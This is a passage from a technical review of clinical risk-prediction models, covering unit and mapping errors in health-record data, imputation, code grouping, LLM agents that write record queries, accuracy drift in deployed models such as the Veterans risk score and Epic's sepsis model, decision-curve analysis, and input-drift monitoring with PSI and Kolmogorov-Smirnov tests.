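The program accepts values up to 20 mg/dL. It can either clip higher values to 20 or discard them as implausible and later fill in the training median of 1.0. The table gives the predicted risk, p, for three patients after the laboratory changes its unit and nobody adds a conversion.

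| True creatinine (mg/dL) | Number received | Risk with correct conversion | Risk if clipped | Risk if discarded and imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88.4 | 5% | 99.9% | 5% |
| 2.0 | 176.8 | 8% | 99.9% | 5% |
| 5.0 | 442 | 28% | 99.9% | 5% |

Clipping makes every patient appear to be in severe kidney failure, and staff would notice the many alerts within hours. If the values are discarded instead, everyone appears to have normal kidneys, so a patient whose creatinine is 5.0 gets the same reassuring score as a healthy one, and nothing on the ward looks unusual. In both cases the model can no longer rank patients, so its AUROC is 0.5.

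Albu and colleagues recommend marking implausible values as missing and imputing them later. This is reasonable for typing errors, provided the program counts the values it discards. If a rule that normally rejects one result in 1,000 suddenly rejects almost every result, the program should withhold the affected scores and alert the model's owner.

Range checks don't catch every unit error. Glucose in mg/dL is about 18 times its value in mmol/L, so a dangerously high level of 25 mmol/L is 450 mg/dL. If the program reads it as 25 mg/dL, the patient appears to have dangerously low glucose, and the error can pass a range check because a real patient could have that level. A value can also be plausible for some patients and not others. A bladder thermometer that slips out of place may read 32°C, which is believable only if doctors are deliberately cooling the patient. Narrower ranges catch more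 errors, but they also discard genuine extreme values from some of the sickest patients.

### Aggregation and scaling

Models often use summaries of several results, such as a daily average. If a patient's creatinine is recorded as 1.0 in the morning and 88.4 that evening, after the laboratory switches from mg/dL to µmol/L, the average is 44.7 but the minimum is still 1.0. A feature based on the minimum would hide the change for that day, while a feature based on the increase would falsely indicate a severe loss of kidney function. The same error can corrupt the label, because definitions of acute kidney injury count a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. Every patient with results before and after the switch within that period would appear to have had acute kidney injury.

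The program should therefore check units and ranges on individual results before it summarises them. A robust summary can also help. To handle slipped thermometers, Albu and colleagues suggest using the highest temperature in 24 hours, which ignores a few hours of low readings. However, the model will then also miss a real drop in temperature.

Scaling then puts features on a common scale, usually by subtracting the mean, μ, and dividing by the standard deviation, σ. With training values of μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.8, a creatinine of 1.0 becomes −0.25, but an unconverted 88.4 becomes 109. A rule that flags anything more than, say, 20 standard deviations from the mean would catch the unconverted value.

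Some programs recalculate μ and σ from each new batch of data. Once every result is in the new unit, the factor of 88.4 cancels:

(88.4x − 88.4μ) / (88.4σ) = (x − μ) / σ

Recalculating the mean and standard deviation from new data removes the unit error, but it would also remove a real change. If every patient's creatinine rose by 30% because the hospital had begun to admit sicker people, the scaled values would stay the same and the model would miss the increase in risk. Recalculating also doesn't correct the unit error during the changeover, when some results are in each unit. It is safer to store the training mean and standard deviation with the model and use them for all later data.

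### Filling gaps

When a result fails to parse, matches no code or falls outside the range, imputation replaces it with a normal value. A more sophisticated imputation method does little to reveal the fault, because its estimate would also look plausible.

More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values may not improve predictions much either. In the Leuven comparison, which predicted bloodstream infections, Gao and colleagues found that indicators for missing values did slightly better than filling gaps with the median or by regression. As in live use, the methods had to fill a new patient's gaps with rules learned from earlier patients, without using the new patient's outcome.

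Combining indicators with more elaborate methods raised the best average AUROC only from 0.782 to 0.783. One of those methods estimated missing values with random forests, and for most features its squared error was less than half that of inserting the average. Better estimates of the inputs therefore did not lead to clearly better predictions. Indicators also needed the least computing time for imputation.

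One of the study's features also shows how an indicator could fail later. The feature was ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, which was rarely ordered after 2017. If a model trained on the study's data, from 2012 and 2013, were used after that, the feature would be missing for nearly all patients, and the indicator could misrepresent them.

Gao and colleagues distinguish measurements that staff thought unnecessary from results that should exist but are missing from the system. A single "missing" value combines the two, but a program could record "not ordered", "ordered but no usable result" and "rejected by a check" as separate values. In the creatinine example, rejected results would increase sharply while the number of tests not ordered stayed the same, which would suggest a technical fault.

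The drawback is that "rejected" may not have appeared in the training data, in which case the model has no sensible weight for it. The hospital must then either use a substitute value with a visible warning or show no score. Developers also often don't report how they handled missing data. For 11 of 16 published models for this infection, they reported neither how much data was missing nor what they did about it.

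### The kidney-disease study

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows how badly a model can perform when many inputs are missing at a new site, and how hard it can be to identify the cause afterwards. Eniolade trained five kinds of model to recognise chronic kidney disease from 24 features, using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, of whom 62.5% had the disease. All five reached an AUROC of 1.00 on 61 patients held back from training.

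Eniolade then applied them to 97 Boston hospital patients from the public demonstration version of MIMIC. The Boston data lacked seven of the 24 features, including urine sugar, appetite and swelling of the feet. Eniolade filled in each one with the median or most common value from the Indian training data, so every Boston patient had the same values for those seven features. AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. The average gap between predicted risks and observed rates rose from at most 0.022 to between 0.68 and 0.76.

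Prevalence was also much lower in Boston, at 23.7%. This can't explain all of the poor calibration, though Eniolade calls it the most direct cause. If the model had been well calibrated before and only prevalence had changed, every patient's odds would have been multiplied by w = (23/74)/(250/150), or about 0.19. No patient's predicted and true risks would then differ by more than (1 − √w)/(1 + √w), or about 0.40, but Eniolade observed gaps of 0.68 to 0.76. A change in prevalence alone also leaves AUROC unchanged.

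The seven missing features don't fully explain the fall in AUROC either. A feature with the same value for every patient can't change their ranking in a logistic regression, so the model lost only what those features would have contributed. It still had creatinine, which alone should have ranked the patients well because Eniolade defined the disease in Boston by a formula based on creatinine, age and sex.

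The figures suggest that the models gave nearly everyone a risk close to 100%. That would produce a calibration gap of 0.763, close to the logistic regression's actual gap of 0.761. In a separate test, the same model assigned exactly one diagnosis to every patient and was right for 23.7% of them, the same as the share with the disease. If almost all scores are tied near the maximum, AUROC will be close to 0.5, as it was when the program clipped creatinine.

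A mapping error might be responsible. The Indian dataset grades albumin from 0 to 5, on the kind of scale used for urine test strips, where a higher grade suggests kidney damage. Eniolade took albumin from the Boston laboratory table and mentions no conversion to grades. If these values were blood levels, which are normally around 4 g/dL, healthy patients would have appeared to be losing large amounts of protein in their urine.

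Urea may have been mismatched too. The training feature was blood urea, while the Boston value was blood urea nitrogen, which is a little less than half the blood urea value for the same patient. Eniolade reports no conversion for urea either. A missing conversion would have made patients look healthier, so it wouldn't explain the high scores.

Retraining the models without the seven absent features, and then without albumin, would help separate these causes. The sample is also very small, with only 23 patients with the disease. Eniolade presents the test as an illustration of distribution shift, not an estimate of how the models would perform in a clinic.

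### Grouping codes with standard vocabularies

Combining detailed codes into broader groups, as the experts did by hand with the Boston measurements, can reduce the number of features lost between hospitals. Standard vocabularies provide ready-made groups. Kiser (2022) tested them in *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*, using models that detect infections after surgery from diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests recorded in the 30 days after the operation. The training data came from 5,775 operations at University of Utah Health, which used an Epic record system. The test data included 15,434 operations at Intermountain Healthcare, which used Cerner.

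Of the 9,559 detailed features at Utah, 4,284 (44.8%) were absent at Intermountain. Most were diagnosis codes. Grouping reduced the Utah features to 805, all of which were also present at Intermountain. The table gives the AUROC of the best model for each infection.

| Infection | Detailed codes, Utah | Detailed codes, Intermountain | Groups, Utah | Groups, Intermountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical site | 0.906 | 0.763 | 0.904 | 0.833 |
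| Pneumonia | 0.953 | 0.683 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.948 | 0.883 |
| Urinary tract | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

Grouping helped most for pneumonia, although Utah had only 44 cases for training and testing. The study's narrow confidence intervals are for the mean of 1,000 resamplings and understate the uncertainty from so few cases. For sepsis, the grouped model was slightly worse at both hospitals, probably because broad groups lose detail that matters. Albu and colleagues advise extracting both the original codes and the groups so that developers can compare them.

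Kiser also tried using the detailed codes, but only those that both hospitals had. For pneumonia, this prevented most of the loss in AUROC, and for sepsis it did slightly better than grouping. But it increased the loss for urinary infections, and it requires data from the second hospital before training, whereas groups can be chosen in advance.

Grouping still requires mapping, and someone had to match the laboratory tests to LOINC by hand. When Kiser grouped one type of data at a time to detect surgical-site infections, grouping laboratory tests reduced the loss in AUROC by only 0.012, compared with 0.054 for drugs and 0.049 for diagnoses. The grouped models were still not ready to use. The sepsis model's F1 score fell from 0.419 at Utah to 0.092 at Intermountain, even though its AUROC at Intermountain was 0.883.

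### Preparing training and live data in the same way

Using the same code for training and live data prevents mismatches like the one in Michigan's ward locations. Albu and colleagues also describe a test for features that use information from the future. The developer processes a complete past admission at once, then replays it in steps, giving the program only the data up to each prediction time. If the features differ, the first run used later data.

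Using the same preprocessing program for training and live use restricts what researchers can do to the training data. If they correct typing errors by hand, the model will learn from clean data and then receive uncorrected data in live use. Every correction therefore has to be a rule that the live program can also apply, and some errors are better left alone. Some features are awkward to calculate live. For example, a prediction service would need data on every patient in a ward to work out how full it is. Albu and colleagues suggest calculating such features in the database query and sending the service only the result.

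Developers should also restrict the model to features that will be available at prediction time. When an entry has a date but no time, as drug orders sometimes do, a cautious developer would treat it as available only at the end of that day. This prevents leakage, but it keeps a morning drug order out of the model until midnight. If most orders come before noon, a developer could assume noon instead, which recovers some information at the risk of using a few orders too early. Checking the strongest features can reveal remaining leaks. If a history of bloodstream infection is by far the best predictor of a new one, the current infection may have entered the history by mistake.

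Shared code would not have caught the creatinine switch, because the program would have applied the same outdated assumption to both datasets. To catch such a change, the hospital needs a record of how each feature changes over time. *Development and validation of an open-source pipeline* describes a summary that gives, for each laboratory test and drug, the first and last dates of use, the numbers of patients and observations, and the lowest and highest values. After the switch to µmol/L, the highest creatinine value would jump. If the laboratory had adopted a new code, the summary would show when the old code was last used and when the new one was first used.

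Albu and colleagues recommend looking at these trends for each ward as well as for the whole hospital, since hospitals often introduce software one ward at a time. A fault on a small ward may hardly change the hospital's average. But 200 features on 30 wards make 6,000 series, many based on few patients, so someone has to decide which ones deserve attention.

Preparing data carefully is slow. Albu and colleagues cite an estimate that extracting and preparing data takes an entire team up to three months, depending on the team's experience and how well tested the hospital's extraction system is.

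### Silent deployment

In silent deployment, a model runs on live data but clinicians don't see its scores. The Michigan team ran its model this way for nearly a year and found differences it could not have found in its warehouse data. Silent deployment tests the whole path from the record to the score, including late entries, failed requests and live mappings. Because the scores are hidden, a faulty model can't affect care, and the model can't change the outcomes used to judge it.

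Comparing live features with the training data doesn't require outcomes, so a few days may be enough. Measuring accuracy takes much longer when the outcome is rare. At Michigan's rate of 188 infections in 356 days, collecting 100 infections would take about six months. Meanwhile, patients go without the model's benefit if it is good, and the hospital pays to run a system nobody uses. The test also can't show how clinicians will respond to alerts, or protect against a unit change the month after it ends. Keeping the automatic checks running after launch would protect against such a change.

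### Language-model agents that write record queries

Hospitals and companies are beginning to use language-model agents to search health records and prepare data. An agent can inspect a database, write a query, look at the result and try again. This could reduce the expert labour required for mapping and unit checks, but agents can also introduce mapping and unit errors.

Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, describe an agent system at the drug company Bayer and test it on questions that each contain a trap. One question is how many patients have blood glucose above 250 mg/dL in a database that mixes units. A query that applies the threshold to the raw numbers will miss a patient at 20 mmol/L (about 360 mg/dL). To pass, the system has to convert the units and remove implausible values first. Other traps include counting old diagnoses as new and including women who have had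 a hysterectomy in cervical screening rates.

The team wrote 156 questions for a hospital-record database in its original format and 153 for a version in a standard format. Each question was graded for one specific error. A fixed program that used language models but could not revise its work avoided that error in 50% of the original-format questions and 49% of the standard-format ones. The best agents reached 83% and 84%, which leaves roughly 26 and 25 failures. Asking agents to criticise their own work helped in one software framework but not consistently in the others. Because answers were not graded for other errors, these scores are an upper limit on the share of correct answers. The graders were language models, and the two main ones agreed on 82% of answers for the original format and 87% for the standard one.

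Thirty-six Bayer staff also used the system in real projects, making 13,002 calls to it between July and September 2026. Ziletti and colleagues report that the errors that mattered most came from queries that ran normally and returned plausible numbers. Some used the wrong unit or population, and others counted billing records instead of hospital stays. Automatically expanded code lists sometimes included too many conditions or left out codes that the database actually used. The paper gives no counts for these errors. Experts often spotted them from implausible zeros or totals that didn't fit clinical experience.

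In *ClinLens*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked both the agents' answers and the work behind them. Their 126 tasks use MIMIC records, notes, heart tracings and scans, and many require the agent to link an examination to the correct hospital stay. The best agent gave the right answer in 68 tasks (54.0%), but its work passed every check in only 37 (29.4%). The team chose difficult tasks, so these rates would probably be higher for ordinary analyses.

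Zhu and colleagues examined where ten other combinations of model and agent design went wrong, all weaker than the best agent. In 840 of 1,010 runs, the first failure was in selecting the right episode, such as a hospital stay or an examination. For example, some agents linked one chest X-ray to several admissions. The checks ran in a fixed order, so this count leaves out later errors in the same runs. Across a larger set of 1,260 runs, 111 of the 194 correct answers came from runs that failed at least one check. In 55 of those, the agent had used the wrong episodes.

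A hospital that tested an agent only on its final answers would have accepted all 111. If the agent also wrote a new query for each patient or each day, an error could affect only some scores, making it harder to trace. Having the agent write the query once would avoid this, because data engineers and clinicians could review it, test it on known patients and run the same version on training and live data.

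## How much accuracy deployed models have lost

A mapping or unit error can suddenly ruin a model's scores, but few studies have followed a model in routine use long enough to show how its accuracy changes over several years. In the largest such study, the positive predictive value of a risk score used by the US Veterans Health Administration fell by more than a fifth in four years, mostly because the outcome it predicts became rarer.

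### The Veterans risk score

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines the Care Assessment Needs score, a logistic regression that estimates a patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Its developers fitted it to records from 2016, and it went into use in January 2019. Every week it gives more than 5 million primary-care patients a risk percentile from 0 to 99. Several parts of the organisation that uses it treat patients at the 90th percentile or above as high-risk.

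The team recalculated the score for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with outcomes up to the following March. The comparison covered 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. Positive predictive value at the 90th percentile fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The false positive rate rose by about 0.34 percentage points, producing 18,288 more false positives in 2020 than the 2016 rate would have.

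The study's yearly counts show why. The table's last two columns are calculated from those counts, so they can differ from the published figures by 0.1 or 0.2.

| December score | Patients with the outcome | Patients flagged | Share of outcomes flagged (sensitivity) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 9.99% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 10.00% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 9.99% | 47.3% | 18.4% |
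| 2019 | 3.13% | 9.99% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 9.99% | 47.8% | 14.2% |

Because the score is a percentile, it flags about 10% of patients every year, however ill they are. PPV then depends on sensitivity and prevalence:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / share flagged

For 2016, this gives a PPV of 0.484 × 3.76 / 9.99, or 18.2%. If sensitivity had stayed the same when prevalence fell to 2.97%, PPV would have been 14.4%. It was actually 14.2%, so the fall in prevalence accounts for 3.8 of the 4.0 percentage points lost. It also accounts for nearly all of the extra false positives, since the number of flags is fixed and fewer of the flagged patients had the outcome. Even with a perfect ranking, PPV would have fallen from 37.6% to 29.7%.

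Kolla and colleagues name falling prevalence and changes in the model's inputs as likely causes of the loss. By 2020, 19 inputs had shifted markedly, including office visits, telehealth, hospital admissions and albumin results. But when the team retrained the model on 2016 data without the shifted inputs, the loss was no smaller on any measure. This is because, as long as a model flags a tenth of patients and identifies about half of the outcomes, its PPV must fall when prevalence falls, whichever inputs it uses.

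The timing of the decline is less clear than the study's summary suggests. Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic, and they found no significant change between the 2016 and 2018 scores. But the largest yearly fall in PPV came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, and neither of the two shorter periods they analysed includes that change. The 90 days after a late-December 2019 score end in late March 2020, so the pandemic can have affected only about the last two weeks. Even if no veteran had been hospitalised or died in those two weeks, the outcome would have become roughly 16% rarer, but it became 20% rarer. Something else probably contributed, such as a change in where veterans went for hospital care or in how the database recorded it.

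Calibration worsened between 2016 and 2020, while AUROC was stable. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, but the share of patients with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so the 2020 predictions were about a quarter too high on average. Recalibrating the predictions would not change who gets flagged, because patients are flagged by percentile, which depends only on how their predictions rank.

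The lower PPV still matters to people who use the flags. The organisation tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which barely changed between the 2018 and 2020 scores (2.9% and 2.8%). But among those who received it, the proportion who neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. The quality measure stayed steady while the patients receiving palliative care changed, although the care itself may have kept some of them out of hospital.

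### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

The best-known case of a deployed model going wrong is still Epic's sepsis model, whose alerts Michigan switched off in April 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, and three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

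Part of that increase came from cancelled operations, which kept relatively healthy patients off the wards. If none of those missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have equalled 14% of the remaining patients. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day. By the fifth week the hospitals had 1,504 alerts a day.

The study by Wong and colleagues shows a large increase in workload, which is a good reason to pause an alert. It can't show how much accuracy the model lost, because they did not measure accuracy. Many of the alerts may have identified patients who really were deteriorating, since they cite evidence that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care. Those patients often had a viral illness, whereas hospitals had designed their response to the alert around bacterial sepsis.

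In November 2022, Epic released a second version of the model, which is trained on each hospital's own data instead of using the same fixed coefficients everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but its PPV was low and it produced many alerts. These results describe one period, so they don't show whether the new version is losing accuracy.

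### Delirium, sepsis and kidney injury in two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found no significant loss of accuracy during the pandemic. Dedalus, a health-software company, trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. It then tested the six models on later patients, up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between any two years for any model.

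The number of alerts was less stable. In Nürtingen it rose for all three conditions, as the table shows.

| Condition | Patients with the condition, 2018 and 2021 | AUROC, 2018 and 2021 | Patients with an alert, 2018 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 14.6%, 17.6% | 0.905, 0.907 | 22.4%, 26.6% |
| Delirium | 2.2%, 2.6% | 0.976, 0.962 | 10.8%, 15.4% |
| Sepsis | 1.7%, 1.7% | 0.963, 0.956 | 11.9%, 17.2% |

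Sepsis was equally common in 2018 and 2021, but the model raised alerts for 45% more patients in 2021. Even if it had caught every case, its PPV would have been at most 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. In the Veterans case, by contrast, the number of flags stayed the same and the outcome became rarer. The increase in alerts in Nürtingen began before the pandemic. The team suggests it happened because each patient's record contained more observations over time, but Bad Oeynhausen's records also grew and alert rates there stayed steady.

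Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis in Nürtingen and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen, but not for kidney injury at either hospital. The team checked whether kidney injury looked stable only because it was common and had more data, but reducing the number of patients or the share with the condition did not produce a shift. The difference more likely comes from the labels, which were based on diagnosis codes assigned at discharge for delirium and sepsis but on laboratory criteria for kidney injury. If coding habits changed, calibration would appear to shift even if patients' true risks stayed the same.

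### What decision-curve analysis found

To find out whether these shifts mattered clinically, the German team used decision-curve analysis, which compares the benefit of acting on a model's predictions with the harm of acting unnecessarily. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it using prostate biopsies. The starting point is the threshold probability, t, the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one such cancer. For N patients, with TP true positives and FP false positives, the formula is

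net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have aggressive cancer, and a test flags 40 of them and 90 of the other 900. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09 × 1/9, or 0.03. This is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men without unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90 × 1/9, which is zero, the same as biopsying none. A decision curve plots these values over a range of thresholds, because doctors and patients weigh the harms differently.

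Net benefit depends on calibration as well as ranking. If a fault divided every predicted risk by ten, AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would appear to have a 4% risk and would probably not have a biopsy.

When the Veterans score was used to flag a tenth of patients, its net benefit fell from 0.91 per 100 patients in 2016 to 0.47 in 2020, if a missed outcome counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary flag. Nearly all of that fall came from the drop in prevalence, as the model still ranked patients about as well as before.

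The German team therefore adjusted its data so that each condition had the same prevalence every year, then compared the curves. It found no significant difference in net benefit between any two years at the thresholds it considered relevant, and concluded that the models had lost none of their clinical usefulness.

The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Vickers and colleagues argue that clinicians should generally choose the strategy with the higher net benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Fewer than 2% of patients in Nürtingen developed sepsis, so a real loss there could easily fail to reach significance.

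The alert thresholds were also very low. The sepsis threshold in Nürtingen was 2.67%, which means the net benefit calculation counts a missed case as about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. About five more false alarms per 100 patients therefore reduce net benefit by only 0.15 per 100, out of a possible 1.7. Nurses who had to answer 45% more alerts on a real ward might weigh missed cases and false alarms differently.

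The test was also easier than live use because the team scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record was nearly complete.

### Changing the database or the definition

The calibration shifts in Germany may have come from changes in how hospitals coded the outcome. In *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025) tested the effect of such changes. They built 475 logistic regressions to predict nine outcomes, such as heart attack and stroke, in seven health databases. For each outcome, they used three patient groups and three or four definitions. One definition of heart attack, for example, accepted any relevant diagnosis code, while another required the code to come from a hospital stay. They then tested each model on data that differed in definition, patient group, database or some combination of these. Their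 main results cover the 237 models built on at least 1,000 patients with the outcome.

| What changed between building and testing | AUROC | Calibration and Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition | Mostly stable | Unstable |
| Patient group | Mostly stable | Unstable |
| Database | Unstable | Unstable |

A new outcome definition affects calibration more than ranking. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients have a stroke code anywhere in their records, and 6 in 1,000 have one from a hospital stay. A model built on the first definition predicts an average risk of 1%, which is two-thirds too high under the second. But the same kinds of patients, such as older people with high blood pressure, are at risk under both definitions, so the model still ranks patients well.

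A new database can change the patients, the meaning of the inputs and which inputs exist at the same time. This resembles a hospital replacing its record system, as in Boston in 2008, whereas a change in coding habits is more like a new outcome definition. These are only analogies, because Reps and colleagues used patients from a single year, 2017, to avoid the pandemic. They also chose their outcome definitions carefully, so a very inaccurate one might lower AUROC more. They did not recalibrate any model, which might have restored much of the lost calibration.

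### Recent evidence on deployed models

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports clearer losses in four models in routine use at a large Russian health-care organisation. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of observation. The table compares results from before launch with those from the seventh month of use onward. The calibration slope comes from a regression of actual outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risks. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

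| Model | AUROC before launch | AUROC in later use | Slope before launch | Slope in later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration worsened sooner than AUROC. In the first six months, the deterioration model's calibration slope fell to 0.88, while its AUROC fell only to 0.81. The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs than with changes in patients' demographics.

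Some of the gap may have appeared at launch, when the models switched from retrospective to live data, as the Michigan infection study suggests. But accuracy kept falling afterwards, so the switch can't explain all of it. Kopanitsa also points out that a model can change the outcomes used to judge it. If an alert leads to treatment that keeps a patient out of intensive care, that patient counts as a false positive, which makes the model look worse than it is. The models are anonymous and come from one organisation, so the results are hard to check.

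Other recent studies apply an unchanged model to past data from successive years. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), the AUROC of a model predicting which children would be admitted fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and the error in its daily bed forecast rose from 2.7 to 10.6. A version retrained every week still had an AUROC of 0.838 in 2024, so most of the loss came from the model's age rather than from patients becoming harder to predict.

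*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) describes a similar model, built on data from 2016 and 2017. Its AUROC was 0.860 in those years and averaged 0.875 over the next six. A hospital that looked only at that average would have thought the model had improved, but the average error in its daily bed forecast rose from 0.04 to 7.42 beds. Most of the deterioration in performance came between 2020 and 2022. The 0.04 figure makes the model look more accurate than it was, because it comes from the training data, where a model's errors tend to cancel out.

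### Is decay the rule?

Kopanitsa endorses the view that dataset shift in medicine is "the rule rather than the exception", and two studies support it. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (2024) reports a small but steady decline in overall performance in every model it tested on British patients. In the MIT and STAT replication, every sepsis model in the main comparison had a lower AUROC by the last period.

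There is also good evidence that models can stay accurate as their training data age. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) used records from Hong Kong to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017, and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2017 data had an AUROC of 0.878, and the one trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, a difference of 0.026.

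Results from live use are harder to interpret. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports stable performance for a hospital warning system until September 2025, but the results for the last eight months come from an informal extension of the study. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) found a modest drop in AUROC when a model that predicts death after surgery went live. The original data included outpatients, who rarely die and are easy to rank as low-risk, so leaving them out could lower AUROC even without any change over time.

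The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they are often based on different measures. Where the record system stayed the same, AUROC usually fell by a few hundredths over several years, and sometimes it did not fall at all. Calibration and alert rates changed more often, including in models with a steady AUROC. An old model may be good enough for years if a team uses it only to decide whom to call first. A hospital that uses the predicted risks to plan beds or trigger treatment has less reason to assume that those risks are still accurate.

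All of this evidence comes from models that somebody chose to study. In a national survey, 70% of US hospitals reported using AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Far fewer models appear in published studies of accuracy over time. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that only 58.1% of hospitals using machine learning in 2024 evaluated and monitored their models after launch. About 71% had checked the accuracy of most or all of their models, but one check can't show whether accuracy has declined.

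It is unclear whether unpublished models perform better or worse than published ones. Researchers may prefer to write about models that fail, and companies about models that hold up. Hospitals that monitor their models are also more likely to notice and fix a broken input, so unmonitored models could well perform worse. Some of the worst failures may never appear in long studies, because a hospital that switches off a model after a few weeks has no later predictions to analyse.

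## Detecting changes in incoming data before outcomes are known

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy only after it knows what happened to the patients. The Veterans score predicts events over the next 90 days, so the hospital must wait at least three months to check it. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* notes that checking some diagnostic models would mean following patients for years or giving them extra tests. Some outcomes are also expensive to collect because someone has to label them by hand, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*.

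Rare outcomes cause a further delay. *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) puts this delay at many months for deaths in hospital. If a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and 40 of them die, an AUROC based on one month of data has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to reliably show a fall from 0.80 to 0.75. The fall would exceed twice the standard error after about three months.

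The inputs arrive within hours, so a hospital can check them every day. A change in the inputs doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate, but it can help staff find a broken data feed long before the outcomes would.

### Counts, delays, gaps and new codes

The simplest checks need almost no statistics.

| Daily check | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of rows from each source and ward | A failed data request, or a ward that has changed software |
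| Time between a measurement and its arrival | A feed that is running late |
| Share of patients with no value for each feature | A retired item number, or results that no longer parse |
| Codes and units that the program has not seen before | A new code edition, or a laboratory that has changed its unit |

Hospitals order fewer tests at weekends, so it makes sense to compare each Sunday's data with data from earlier Sundays. The monitoring program also has to count missing values before imputation fills them in. A list of diagnosis codes absent from the training data would have grown within days in October 2015, when US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10.

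These checks can't detect a change in the values if the codes and units stay the same. Clalit's new LDH kit caused such a change, which Clalit found by monitoring the distributions of the model's inputs.

### Comparing one feature at a time

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a feature's distribution has moved. The user divides the feature's values into categories and compares each category's share in the training data, p, with its share in the new data, q:

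PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Suppose the missing rate of a feature rises from 10% to 30%.

| Category | p | q | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Recorded | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.27 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no important change and one of 0.25 or more means a large change (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*). The rise to 30% would therefore count as large. But a rise from 1% to 5% gives a PSI of only 0.07, even though it could mean that a whole ward has stopped sending results. Simple limits on the missing rate work better for features that are almost always present.

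The shares used to calculate the PSI have to be proportions. Lu and colleagues used percentages, which makes the PSI 100 times too large. They report a value of 2.96 for the change in US cancer patients' ages between 2000 and 2016, but the correct figure is about 0.03, well below the lower cut-off.

The index has two other weaknesses. If a category is empty in one of the datasets, as happens with a new code, the logarithm is undefined, and the result depends on the small number the software uses in place of zero. Small samples also inflate the index. With ten categories and 50 new patients, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18, so a small ward would often seem to have changed.

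For continuous features, such as creatinine, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test avoids the need for categories. It compares the two cumulative distributions, F, which give the share of results at or below each value x, and finds the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_training(x) − F_new(x)|

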